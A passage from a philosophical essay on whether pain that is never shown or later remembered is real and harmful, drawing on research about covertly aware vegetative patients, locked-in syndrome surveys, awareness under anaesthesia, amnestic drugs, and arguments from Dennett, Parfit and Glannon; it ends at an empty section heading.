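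We can learn more from the tests about recovery. Hawkins reports that, in one study of patients with recent injuries, those diagnosed as vegetative who followed commands covertly were over four times as likely as the others to regain enough independence within a year to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day. Several professional societies now recommend routine testing. But Hawkins, who cares for such patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, warns against too much optimism, because about 60% of those who respond covertly will not recover even partial independence, and between 15% and 30% will never regain consciousness. Presumably this means that they will never show it, since the test suggests that they are already conscious. For these patients, their present quality of life matters most.

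### What their lives might be like

The man who answered twelve questions gave the most direct evidence on this. According to Graham, he repeatedly said he was not in pain, and he said he still enjoyed watching hockey on television. He also knew the name of his support worker, whom he had met only after his injury, so he could still learn about the people around him.

Graham collects other evidence that needs more interpretation. Lorina Naci and colleagues showed a suspenseful film to a patient who had been unresponsive for 16 years, and his brain activity rose and fell much as it did in healthy viewers. In the film, a child points a gun at people, and a viewer has to grasp what the child doesn't know to find this tense. In another study, researchers told jokes to two patients diagnosed as vegetative and recorded tiny movements in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. One patient, who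 had also passed the imagery test, responded as healthy listeners did, with more activity in the smiling muscles and less in the frowning ones.

These results suggest that some covertly aware patients can follow a story and find things funny. They don't show that most can, because each result depends on one patient, and a patient with very little awareness would be unlikely to produce such a clear result. Graham also thinks covertly aware patients can probably feel pain, since being conscious of anything seems to require some of the same brain connections as being conscious of pain.

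A patient who can follow a conversation can also suffer in ways that have little to do with her body. She may hear visitors talk about her as though she weren't there, or hear her mother crying. Hawkins thinks doctors who focus on pain overlook this distress. She adds that healthy people cope with dark thoughts partly by distracting themselves, which is much harder for a patient who can't turn on a radio.

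### What locked-in patients report

With so little direct evidence, researchers have looked to people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost as paralysed but can answer questions. The best-known survey is by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011). Graham reports that 72% of their 65 respondents said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life. If their hearts stopped, 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them, although only 7% wished for euthanasia.

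Many people have been surprised that most patients with locked-in syndrome are happy. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) say in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than caregivers and relatives assume. This quality of life also seems to last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed patients over six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. Of the 39 patients Graham describes, nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the one person who had wanted euthanasia at the start no longer did.

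The results of these surveys depend heavily on who answers them. A patient has to be alive, able to communicate, usually with someone's help, and willing to take part. The people in the deepest despair may be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, and a six-year follow-up leaves out everyone who died in between. The samples are also small. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 patients in Poland. Svernling and colleagues found ten people in a national Swedish register, and four of them took part in the questionnaires and interviews.

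Non-response could have inflated the share of happy patients in the 2011 survey. If one patient had declined for every patient who answered, and everyone who declined was unhappy, the share would drop from 72% to 36%. The response rate here is invented and the assumption about those who declined is the worst case, yet over a third of the patients would still be happy. The surveys refute the claim that life in such a body is bound to be miserable, but they are much weaker evidence about how many patients are content.

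Even people who can communicate may suffer without anyone noticing. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents said they had pain, and most of those 25 said they did not tell the clinical staff. The pain affected their sleep and thinking. If patients who can communicate often don't report their pain, the lack of complaints from those who cannot is very poor evidence that they are comfortable.

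The surveys' implications for covertly aware patients are less clear. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the surveys apply to patients with no means of communication, whose situation might be worse than solitary confinement. Graham replies that a patient can have a valuable relationship with the people who look after her even if she cannot answer them. He points out that the best predictor of a good quality of life among locked-in patients is how much social support they feel they have. But while a patient may feel well supported if her family knows she is listening, she probably won't if all her carers believe she is unaware, as they are likely to until someone tests her.

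### Whether such a life is worth continuing

Graham, Weijer and colleagues (2015), in *An Ethics of Welfare for Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative With Covert Awareness*, argue that these patients probably have sentient interests and that such interests are enough for moral status, so others are obliged to take the patients' welfare into account. A harder question is how much these patients would gain from living longer, since a patient's pain might matter a great deal even if she would gain little.

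The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that the brain tests show the kind of consciousness that would give a patient a serious interest in continuing to live. In *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, which presents joint work with Will Davies, he compares patients who pass these tests with people who have akinetic mutism, who can follow instructions and answer questions when prompted but, on the philosopher Colin Klein's interpretation, can't form intentions of their own. The two groups have damage to much the same parts of the brain. Levy suggests that the patients in the scanner may also act only when prompted. If so, their responses are poor evidence of agency or of consciousness at other times.

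Klein himself thinks the patients are conscious, though perhaps with very little in their minds. Some people who recover from akinetic mutism remember what happened around them, but Levy replies that a person can later recall information she wasn't conscious of when she took it in.

One reader of Levy's post objected that bedside examinations rely on the same inference. If following an instruction in a scanner doesn't show awareness, it isn't obvious why following one at the bedside should. Levy largely accepts this and is sceptical about some of the behaviour that doctors use to diagnose the minimally conscious state. That is consistent, but it makes his position much more radical than a doubt about brain scans. The man who knew his support worker's name is also hard to fit into the comparison. He must have learned the name outside the scanner, on ordinary days when no researcher was prompting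 him. This doesn't prove that he was conscious on those days, but it suggests that he could do more than occasionally answer a question.

Levy's second argument is that an interest in continuing to live requires something like access consciousness, not just experiences. A being needs information available for thought if it is to want things for its future or conceive of itself as lasting through time. This argument is in tension with his doubts about the tests, since access is what they are best at detecting. A patient who keeps an instruction in mind and uses it to answer a question has information available for reasoning. Levy could reply that this access is too brief and too dependent on prompts to support any plans, which may be true of some patients. He grants that if the patients are conscious, they could probably feel pain and pleasure, and that these plausibly matter in themselves.

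Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu accept that some of these patients may be conscious but deny that this settles whether continued life is good for them. They consider two kinds of patient. One has experiences but hardly any thoughts or desires, and little connects her present to her future, so on Jeff McMahan's account of the interest in living she loses little by dying. The other has kept much of her mind, and she may understand what has happened to her and still want the work, company and independence she has lost. Kahane and Savulescu think she may be even worse off. In their paper with Wilkinson, they conclude that finding that a patient is conscious may, paradoxically, give doctors more reason to stop life-sustaining treatment, because treatment can harm a patient who can suffer.

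This argument depends on the claim that a being can be harmed without being able to show it. If a patient's life can go so badly that death would be better for her, it can go that badly even when she cannot communicate. Kahane and Savulescu therefore agree with Graham that these patients have a welfare, but disagree about how high it is.

Graham's thesis, *The Moral Status and Welfare of Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative With Covert Awareness* (2016), cites a 2005 poll in which 87% of respondents said they would not want to be kept alive in a permanent vegetative state. Graham doesn't think this is much evidence of the patients' welfare, because healthy people consistently underestimate how well people with severe disabilities are doing. They concentrate on what a disability would take away and forget how far people adapt. For example, someone with terminal cancer may stop caring about her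 career and care more about her family, and then a stalled career no longer makes her life worse.

One might object that lowering one's expectations isn't the same as being well off. People sometimes say they are content in abusive relationships, and we don't take their word for it. Graham answers that it depends on whether the person would endorse the change if she thought it over. A golfer who isn't good enough to turn professional may become an instructor and be glad he did, and he is better off than if he had kept failing. This seems right, but as Graham admits, there is very little direct evidence that covertly aware patients adapt in the same way.

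He then considers the three theories of welfare and finds that none shows these lives to be worse than death. On hedonism, a lot depends on care, which can relieve much of the pain and provide some pleasure. On desire theories, the answer depends on what the patients now want, which we don't know. These lives do worst on objective list theories, because goods such as achievement are mostly out of reach, but a patient might still learn things, enjoy beauty and know that others care for her. *The ethical relevance of the unconscious* describes a more modest test proposed by the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. Her two candidates for the minimum that life needs to be good for someone are the ability to care about something and the ability to relate to other people. Caring in her sense takes little intellect. A person has to be able to pick something out, recognise it over time and have feelings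 about it. A man who enjoys watching hockey seems to meet these conditions.

Because the evidence is so thin, the conclusion depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Graham puts it on the pessimists, because causing or allowing someone's death normally harms them. But death normally harms people because their lives would have been worth living, and whether that is true of these patients is the point in dispute. Kahane and Savulescu could equally well say that keeping a suffering person alive normally harms her. Graham's argument is better at showing that the pessimists haven't made their case than at showing that they are wrong, and he doesn't claim much more than this. He concedes that many patients diagnosed as vegetative lie in long-term care with little stimulation, perhaps in pain because nobody moves them, and that the good in such a life may not outweigh the bad. Some of this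 results from how patients are treated rather than from the injury itself. Moving a patient more often might spare her pain, and turning on a television might make her day better.

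## Whether an experience must be remembered to be felt

Scott Smith and the woman in Hawkins's example who failed the scanner test could both describe their experiences afterwards. To test the view that an experience is real only if the person can show or remember it, we have to look at people who can do neither. Surgical patients are the obvious group, because anaesthetists often give them one drug that paralyses and another that disrupts memory. If such a patient wakes up remembering nothing, she may have felt pain and forgotten it, or she may have felt nothing. Whether she felt pain is a question of fact, and it comes before the question of whether forgotten pain is bad for her.

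### Dennett's imaginary anaesthetic

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an extreme version of this patient in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), which he reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms*. He imagined that the surgeons who had mistaken curare for an anaesthetic had added a second drug. This drug would have no effect for some hours, so the patient would feel and remember normally throughout the operation, and then it would erase all memory of those hours. He called the mixture "curare-cum-amnestic". A patient given it would lie still, fully conscious and in agony, while the surgeon cut. After she recovered, she couldn't tell from memory that she hadn't been anaesthetised.

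Dennett then asked how we know that ordinary anaesthetics are any different. Anaesthetists did routinely give curare, and several of their other drugs caused amnesia. One anaesthetist told him that when they suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, an amnestic, "to get us off the hook". A pharmacology textbook used the phrase "obstetrical amnesia or analgesia" when discussing pain relief in childbirth, as if forgetting a pain and not feeling it were much the same.

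If a drug erases memory completely, the patient will report no pain whether she was in agony or felt nothing, so we can't tell which from her report. Dennett thought doctors could reasonably rely on the absence of complaints in daily practice, but that it didn't prove the drugs prevent pain. He did not claim that surgical patients are in agony.

The timing of the second drug is also a problem for the view that pain requires later memory. Suppose a surgeon operates on two patients at ten o'clock, when both are in exactly the same state. At two, the drug takes effect in one patient but fails in the other, who remembers everything. If pain had to be remembered to be real, only the patient who remembers was in pain at ten, because of something that happened four hours later. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to require only a memory that forms during the pain, and that memory might be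 very short.

Kind and Rapaport (2011) answered a similar question from someone who remembered nothing of a colonoscopy, although an observer could have seen that the procedure was extremely painful. Kind asked whether we would accept $10,000 for an hour of torture if a drug would then make us forget it. Our reluctance suggests that we expect to feel the torture. This is evidence of what people believe, but not of what the patient felt. Kind also pointed out that colonoscopy patients usually get a painkiller too, so the patient may have felt no real pain.

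Dennett proposed finding out what a particular drug does by looking at its effects in the brain. He thought it begged the question to say that anaesthetised patients are unconscious and that unconscious people can't feel pain, when the main evidence of unconsciousness was that patients didn't wake up when prodded and remembered nothing later. A better reason is that general anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but they fade there instead of setting off the usual spread of activity. At the deepest levels of anaesthesia, almost the whole central nervous system shuts down. But those levels are dangerous, and Dennett noted that anaesthetists were moving towards lighter anaesthesia, supplemented with paralysing and amnestic drugs. His answer is therefore least reassuring for patients given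 this combination, who most resemble the patient he imagined.

### Patients with one free hand

Dennett acknowledged that a patient under his mixture could signal if someone connected her motor nerves to a suitable device. Anaesthetists have a simpler method, the isolated forearm technique, which uses the same kind of tourniquet that let paralysed volunteers answer questions with one hand. The anaesthetist inflates the tourniquet after giving the anaesthetic but before injecting the muscle relaxant. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze twice if she is in pain. Researchers say a patient who responds has "connected consciousness", meaning she is conscious of the outside world.

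Robert Sanders and colleagues used the technique with 260 adults at six sites for *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017). Twelve patients (4.6%) squeezed on command, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. An anaesthetist relying on bodily signs of stress would have missed half of the responders, who showed none.

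In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) found a higher rate of response in patients aged 18 to 40, with 37 of the 338 who completed the study (11%) responding to commands. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*, about half of the responders signalled pain, and nobody remembered the commands, although one participant recalled the surgery.

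Both studies tested patients just after doctors had put a breathing tube into the windpipe, not during surgery. Doctors sometimes give one dose of anaesthetic to put a patient to sleep and then a muscle relaxant before inserting the tube. Lennertz and colleagues found that giving anaesthetic continuously during this period reduced the odds of a response by more than half. The studies show that some patients are responsive, and sometimes in pain, at this stage, when the anaesthetic may be too light, but they don't show that one patient in ten feels pain during surgery.

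These rates are much higher than the usual figures for awareness under anaesthesia. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, cites a British national audit's figure of 1 in 8,000 for operations with muscle relaxants. Part of the gap comes from what doctors count as awareness. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* treats recall as a component of awareness, so it cannot be measured until the operation is over. This definition excludes a patient who squeezes twice to say she is in pain and then forgets.

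The studies also show that a patient's failure to report a memory later is only weak evidence that she was unresponsive. Across the studies, 49 patients responded to commands, and none reported remembering them. If the researchers questioned all 49, we can be fairly confident that at least 94% of such patients forget. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that a patient was responsive after intubation, and then learns that the patient remembers nothing. Even if every unresponsive patient also remembers nothing, the doctor should lower the estimate only to about 4.7%.

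A hand squeeze may not be a sign of consciousness, so Lennertz and colleagues checked whether patients also moved after hearing something meaningless. Thirteen moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If patients had been equally likely to move after either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The four presumably moved by chance, and some of the thirteen probably did too, so the result is decent but not overwhelming evidence that patients were responding to what the words meant.

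Pandit is cautious for another reason. Patients with a free forearm rarely move it of their own accord, though we might expect someone in pain to wave for help. By contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant often move when the surgeon cuts, but in two trials with 300 such patients, none moved on command. Pandit suggests that paralysis rouses the brain, because the cortex becomes more active when the brain sends an instruction to move and no movement follows. If he is right, we shouldn't apply the forearm results to operations without muscle relaxants. But a more aroused brain would, if anything, be more likely to feel pain.

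Pandit leaves open whether the movements are voluntary or conscious. These patients may only act when prompted and experience very little, a doubt Levy also raises about patients in scanners. Still, to answer the question about pain, a patient has to understand it, register whether she is in pain and choose between one squeeze and two. This is strong evidence of access consciousness, and in ordinary life we would take the same answer as evidence of pain. It would be odd to reject that evidence only because the patient later forgot giving the answer.

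A patient who doesn't squeeze a hand on command may still be feeling something. *General Anesthesia* distinguishes connected consciousness from disconnected consciousness, in which a person has experiences cut off from her surroundings, as in a dream. Someone in a disconnected state wouldn't respond to the command. The paper reports that patients rarely remember either state.

Brain monitors don't separate these patients reliably enough to provide the internal evidence that Dennett wanted. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, responders had an average reading of 52 after intubation, compared with 43 for the others, but the two groups' readings overlapped a great deal. Pandit cites volunteers whose readings fell as low as 44 while they were paralysed but fully awake. *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* adds that some measures designed not to rely on behaviour have failed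 to detect people who could respond with a free hand.

### Midazolam and ketamine

Patients who are barely responsive can give only crude signals. In *Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes in Memory, Pain, and Fear*, Vogt, Ibinson and colleagues (2021) studied the relation between pain and memory in 26 healthy volunteers who could give ratings. They compared the sedative midazolam with ketamine, an anaesthetic that relieves pain at low doses. The volunteers were to receive the two drugs in separate sessions, each after a control period on saline.

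The researchers set an electric shock to the finger at a strength that each volunteer rated about 7 out of 10. The volunteers then lay in a scanner, listened to words and pressed a button to say whether each word meant something alive. A one-second shock followed a third of the words. The next day, the volunteers heard the same words mixed with an equal number of new ones. They had to say whether they remembered specific details of hearing each word, merely found it familiar, or thought it was new.

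Counting correct answers would be misleading, because someone who claims to remember every word will be right about all the old ones. The researchers used a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to correct for this:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of old words that a person claims to remember, and the false alarm rate is the share of new words that she claims to remember. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who claims to remember 98% of the old words and 98% of the new ones has a d′ of zero, since she can't tell old words from new ones.

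| | Saline | Midazolam | Ketamine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pain rating out of 10 | 6.8 and 6.6 | 6.4 to 6.7 | 4.9 to 5.1 |
| Next-day recollection (median d′) | 1.78 | 0.73 | 1.55 |

The two saline pain ratings come from the midazolam and ketamine sessions respectively. To illustrate the difference in memory, suppose a volunteer wrongly claims to remember 10% of the new words. A d′ of 1.78 then means she remembers about 69% of the old words, and a d′ of 0.73 means she remembers about 29%.

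Midazolam greatly reduced recollection, but any effect on pain was too small for the study to detect. Ketamine reduced pain by a median of 1.6 points without a statistically significant effect on recollection. If midazolam had impaired memory only by making people less conscious of everything, we would expect their pain to fall too. The ketamine results make it harder to argue that such ratings are too crude to register a change in pain.

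The study has several limits. The volunteers were only lightly sedated and answered more than 98% of the time, so they were far more alert than surgical patients. Eight of the 26 didn't return for their second drug session. Vogt and colleagues tested memory for the words, not the pain, so they did not show that anyone forgot the shocks. The volunteers also rated their pain at the end of each block of words, so they had to remember the shocks long enough to rate them. The results show that pain can stay much the same while a drug disrupts next-day memory of what else was happening, but not that pain could survive the loss of all memory.

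### How short a memory can be

We can find where the thesis stops being secure by considering shorter and shorter memory spans. Most adults have forgotten nearly all the scraped knees of their childhood, and nobody concludes that those didn't hurt. Some patients who complained aloud when propofol burned them had forgotten it by the next day. People with severe amnesia can forget within minutes what caused an emotion and still feel it. In all these cases, the person can say she is in pain while it is happening, and forgetting it later doesn't undermine what she said.

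Next, suppose that her memory lasts only a few seconds. She could still answer a short question about her pain, because she would only have to keep the question in mind while she answered, as a patient with a free hand keeps an instruction in mind while she squeezes. She wouldn't know how long the pain had lasted, and she would experience an hour of it as a series of short, overlapping stretches. But it could hurt for the whole hour, because she wouldn't need to remember how it felt at eleven to feel it at noon.

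Over about a second, memory is harder to separate from the experience itself. A throbbing pain feels like throbbing only if each surge seems to follow a lull. Philosophers use the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time that we seem to experience as present, and they disagree about how it works. On one account, each momentary experience includes a trace of what has just passed, so some retention is part of feeling a throb. On another, the experience itself lasts for the whole stretch, so no memory is needed. Both accounts are compatible with the thesis, since premise 2 is only that a pain can be felt without *later* memory of it.

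A drug that erased every trace of each moment after a twentieth of a second would stop a patient from feeling throbbing or dreading what was coming, and might leave her no time to want the pain to stop. She might still feel a steady burn, since it is much the same from one moment to the next and each moment might contain everything a burn needs. Whether she could feel it depends on what consciousness is. Dennett (2001) quotes the psychologist Bernard Baars's description of consciousness as the work of many specialised processes that share a working memory, whose contents can be broadcast to the whole system. If consciousness consists in this, she would never feel a signal that disappeared before the broadcast. A theory that allows feeling without access could imply that she does feel the burn.

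Asking a patient cannot settle whether she felt a pain that she instantly forgot. One model in Dennett's *Brainstorms* places a memory store between experience and speech, so that even "this hurts" is a report from very recent memory. If she felt a burn and instantly forgot it, she would have no more to report than if she had never felt it. Dennett later argued that over such short intervals there is no fact about which of these happened. Others think there is a fact but that we may never be able to discover it. Either way, the claim that a pain can be felt without being remembered is not secure for pains forgotten instantly, although it remains secure for pains that someone can hold in mind for a few seconds.

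The boundary may differ between beings. Dennett imagined a conscious being exactly like us except that everything in it happens ten thousand times more slowly. It would take nearly three hours to experience what we experience in one second. A drug that erased its memory after an hour would affect it as a drug that erased memory after about a third of a second would affect us.

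## Whether forgotten pain is bad for the one who had it

A patient who squeezes a hand twice to signal pain, and remembers nothing the next day, very probably felt something. If she felt pain, then according to Premise 1 of the argument for the thesis, it harmed her when it occurred. Some people doubt this, including some of the doctors who give amnestic drugs. This is a question about value, so no brain scan could settle it. But we can ask what people want for themselves when they know they will forget, and whether those wants make sense.

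### Parfit's past and future operations

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the best-known case, which appears in his *Reasons and Persons* and *Rationality and Time* (1984). He imagines that he is in hospital for an operation that is safe and always works. It is extremely painful, because he has to cooperate with the surgeon and so can't have an anaesthetic. Afterwards a drug removes his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up not knowing whether he has had the operation yet. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest ever performed, or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she can't remember which. While she goes to check, he hopes that he has already suffered for ten hours.

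The patient's relief makes sense only if the coming hour of pain is worth avoiding even though he wouldn't remember it. Both operations end in amnesia, so if forgotten pain did no harm, the hour to come would be as harmless as the ten hours already past, and he would have no reason to care which patient he was. The fact that the ten hours don't trouble him therefore doesn't show that forgotten pain doesn't matter.

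Parfit explains the preference for the ten hours with a second case that involves no amnesia. In it, he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has another hour to come. He would still prefer the five. So he prefers pain to be in the past whether or not he has forgotten it, and the preference can't be evidence that forgetting makes pain harmless. Parfit calls this attitude the bias towards the future. He included the drug in the first case only to make the comparison fair, since nobody has memories of a future pain either.

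Wanting a pain to be over is different from judging that it did no harm. A patient who hopes he has already had the ten hours is hoping for a life with nine more hours of agony, and he can admit that this life is worse. Philosophers disagree about whether his hope is rational. In a later interview, Parfit (1995) inclined to the view that "now" is no more objective than "here", which would support caring equally about past and future pain. On that view, the ten hours should trouble the patient as much as if they were still to come. Even if Parfit was wrong and it may be rational for the patient to care less about past pain, it doesn't follow that the ten hours weren't bad for him.

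Parfit expected most people to share his preference. Weijers (2019), in *What's Going On with Parfit's Surgery Cases?*, reported that 71% of 91 students did. But when he gave other students simpler versions of the story, between 72% and 75% preferred to have the shorter operation still to come. Weijers thinks the amnesia explains the original result, because it makes the past suffering seem as though it had never happened. This is hard to establish from his surveys. He lists some of the simpler versions as including amnesia too, and 84% of students shared Parfit's preference in the second case, where nobody forgets anything. (Weijers puts that down to students' dislike of suffering on two separate days.)

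Neither answer fits the view that forgotten pain is harmless. The students who chose ten hours of pain in the past were avoiding a future hour of pain that they would forget. Any who were told about the amnesia and still chose the future hour were avoiding ten hours of pain that they would already have forgotten. A student who thought forgotten pain was harmless should have been indifferent, but the survey didn't offer that option.

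People also prefer bad experiences to be in the past when the story involves no drug. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, asked people to imagine being an astronaut who either ate a hated meal ten times in the past or will eat it once tomorrow. About 63% preferred the ten past meals, and 18% preferred the one to come. When the meal was a favourite, 66% preferred ten in the past to one tomorrow, so they can't have thought that past pleasures don't count, though they might have been valuing the happy memories.

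### Whether to fear a pain one will forget

A patient deciding whether to have a painful procedure under an amnestic drug faces pain that is still to come. In *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, Carbonell (2014) argues that the prospect of amnesia gives the patient no reason not to fear the procedure. Carbonell thinks three mistakes in reasoning might explain why people believe otherwise.

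One is about personal identity. A patient may half-believe that the person who suffers on the table will be somebody else, since no memory will connect them. This is partly right, because forgetting does break psychological continuity, but the break comes after the pain. In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* reproduced on a quotations website, Parfit describes sleeping pills that erased his memory of the half hour before he fell asleep. During that half hour he was psychologically continuous with his past but not with his future. Similarly, the patient on the table remembers arriving at the hospital and may be worrying about who will collect her children. She is connected to the woman who signed the consent form just as any of us are connected to ourselves this morning. Parfit mentions writers who think one can ignore future suffering after a "double dose of amnesia", with no memories during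 the suffering and none of it later. He finds even that controversial, and the patient in his own example only forgets the suffering afterward.

A patient who expects to forget a painful procedure can also be mistaken about what she is anticipating. Picturing herself feeling fine in the recovery room will reassure her, but she was afraid of the procedure itself. In an example from Parfit, a man who knows he is about to die learns that his death will be painful. He will never remember the pain, but it would be absurd to tell him that he therefore has no reason for concern.

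The last mistake is to treat the absence of remembered pain as evidence that a procedure doesn't hurt. A patient who remembers no pain from three procedures under midazolam can't conclude from this that a fourth won't hurt, because, as with the drug that Dennett imagined, she would remember no pain whether or not she had felt any. She can predict only that she won't remember any pain from the fourth.

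Carbonell's conclusion is most convincing when it is about the pain itself. A patient may also fear having nightmares or losing her nerve before the next operation, and amnesia makes both less likely. So a doctor who says "you won't remember a thing" gives her a good reason to be less afraid of the weeks afterwards, but his words would mislead her if she took them to mean that the operation won't hurt.

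### As if nothing had happened

Some doctors do seem to mean more than this. In *Iatrogenic Torture*, Marks (2008) describes being offered a sedative before an injection that would sting for about five seconds. His doctor admitted that sedated patients sometimes cry or shout when the needle goes in, but said, "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen."

This is false if taken literally, but there is a serious argument behind it. Imagine twin sisters who have the same operation on the same morning. One has a perfect anaesthetic. The other is awake and in agony, but a drug then erases every trace of the pain from her brain, including any implicit memory, and her body heals equally well. By evening, the sisters are in the same condition, with the same moods and plans, and neither has any complaint. On a natural view, harming someone means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have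 been, and nobody could find any way in which the second sister is now worse off than the first.

This is a good argument that she is no worse off in the evening. In the morning, however, one sister was in agony and the other was asleep. To show that the pain never harmed her, we would also have to claim that a harm must outlast the event that causes it, and hardly anyone would accept the consequences. Suppose the agony had lasted twenty years before the drug erased it. The claim implies that the only thing wrong with those years was that she could have spent them on other things, which is very hard to believe. Marks, who went on to decline the sedative, made a similar point to his doctor. After we die we remember nothing, so by the doctor's principle no pain in anyone's life ever happened. The doctor replied that only the living can fail to remember something. But forgotten pain seemed harmless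 because it left the patient with nothing to live with afterwards, and that is at least as true once the patient has died.

A more moderate view is that forgotten pain is bad but not very bad. Savulescu, in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, suggests that a past pain we can't remember may be better than a present or future one, and asks whether it is still bad for a person. A difficulty with discounting such pain for being past is that whether a pain is past depends on when we ask. Doctors and patients choose an anaesthetic before an operation, when all of the pain is still to come. The discount would have to come from the forgetting alone, and the sisters' case gives no reason to discount the morning.

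Real patients are also not much like the second sister, since they may keep an implicit trace of what they can't recall. And it is unclear how much of a pain anyone can recall, even without a drug. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues that nobody can conjure up the basic "ouch" of a past pain the way we can close our eyes and picture red. Coninx, Ling and McCarroll reply in *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia* that this goes too far, since some women vividly recall labour pain when they watch recordings of themselves giving birth. But if Montero were right, anyone who thinks that pain harms us only if we can bring back how it felt would have to conclude that no past pain has harmed anybody.

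### The exchange over Glannon's view

In 2014 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by the philosopher Walter Glannon about patients who wake during surgery, along with several replies. Glannon holds that an event harms a person when it defeats her interests and makes her worse off, and that pain under anaesthesia does this whether or not she remembers it. He separates this harm from fear of more pain and from lasting trauma, which both depend on memory. A patient can fear more pain only if she retains some memory of the pain she has just had. If an anaesthetist blocks the memory, the patient is harmed only while she feels the pain.

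Glannon therefore thinks anaesthetists can be right to give a drug that blocks memory, even without the patient's consent. He describes a woman who was awake during a biopsy, heard someone say that the sample was cancerous and became extremely upset. The anaesthetist immediately gave her propofol to stop her from forming a memory of the remark, and afterwards she couldn't recall it. The drug spared her the memory of how she found out, but it didn't undo the distress she had already felt, and presumably somebody had to give her the news again.

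The anaesthetist Andrew Davidson explains in *Fiddling with memory* (2014) that propofol and midazolam interfere with memories of what happens after a patient receives them, but that no drug had yet been shown to erase an established memory in humans. An anaesthetist who discovers the problem an hour late therefore can't use these drugs to erase the patient's memory of it.

Levy (2014), in *The harm of intraoperative awareness*, questioned whether felt pain is the main issue. He granted that the feeling may be bad in itself, but suggested that access consciousness may matter more. Glannon (2014), in *Intraoperative awareness*, reported that Levy's evidence included pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with brain damage say that they feel pain but don't mind it. If they feel the pain and it doesn't harm them, the harm of pain must come from something other than how it feels. Glannon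 replied that this doesn't show that pain has no felt aspect, though he accepted that midazolam might calm patients in a somewhat similar way.

Pain asymbolia does show that the sensation of pain can occur without being bad for anyone, so premise 1 has to be about experiences that feel bad to the person, not every sensation called a pain. But it is a poor argument against the harm of forgotten pain. People with asymbolia don't mind their pain while they have it, whereas a patient who begs the surgeon to stop clearly does, even if she has forgotten it by that afternoon. The comparison with midazolam raises a more worrying factual question. In the experiment described earlier, volunteers' pain ratings hardly changed on midazolam, but a person could give a pain the same number and be less bothered by it. If the drug does this, sedated patients suffer less than their ratings suggest, for a reason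 unrelated to forgetting.

Davidson also argued that near-perfect amnesia occurs in real life. His examples, reported in Salis and Brenna's *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (2022), were infants and people with dementia, who may form no lasting memories of what happens to them. He added that doctors who use conscious sedation, for instance to set a broken bone, already act as though some pain is permissible if the patient will forget it.

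That is a fair description of the practice, but doctors can have two different reasons for it. They may think that avoiding the risks of a general anaesthetic justifies a few minutes of pain, or they may think that the pain doesn't matter because the patient will forget it. Only the second reason conflicts with premise 1, and it would apply just as well to patients who always forget. Marks notes that doctors have used it to justify operating on premature babies without anaesthesia. Anyone who finds that shocking should be suspicious of the same reason when someone gives it for a sedated adult.

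### Felt pain and remembered pain

Salis and Brenna use the distinction between pain and its aftermath to explain what painkillers and amnestics are for. They call the immediate sensation "phenomenal pain" and everything else in a painful experience, such as the memory and the changes in mood and behaviour that follow, "abstract pain". In their theory, painkillers treat phenomenal pain and amnestics treat abstract pain. Salis and Brenna then ask why a patient who will forget the pain needs a painkiller at all.

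Part of Salis and Brenna's answer is physical. Tissue damage raises blood pressure, stress hormones and blood sugar even if the patient recalls nothing and, if untreated, can lead to poor wound healing, infection and chronic pain. Doctors therefore have a reason to give painkillers even if they care only about the patient's later health. Salis and Brenna know of nowhere that gives amnestics without pain relief, and they think this is how it should be.

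In principle, though, doctors could treat these effects with one drug for blood pressure and another for blood sugar, and leave the pain alone. Whether that would harm the patient depends on what counts as harm. Salis and Brenna define it as a *lasting* fall in wellbeing below what a rational person would find acceptable. They don't want an ordinary injection to count as harm, since otherwise doctors could hardly do anything without breaking their duty to do no harm. They suggest that similar reasoning justifies conscious sedation, though this has gone unnoticed. Doctors give enough painkiller to keep the pain just below the level that causes physical harm, and an amnestic so that the patient doesn't remember the remaining pain.

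Defining harm as "lasting" assumes an answer to the question, because it means that an hour of severe pain that leaves no trace can't be a harm, however much the patient screams. We can justify injections without this definition by saying that a needle does a tiny harm for the sake of a large benefit, just as the doctor hurt the woman while mending her shoulder. The paper also calls reducing pain still further, once it is no longer physically dangerous, "a purely ethical imperative". This is hard to explain if pain at that level does the patient no harm. If pain is bad for her while she feels it, there is an obvious reason to relieve it even when it has no after-effects.

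### The peak-end rule

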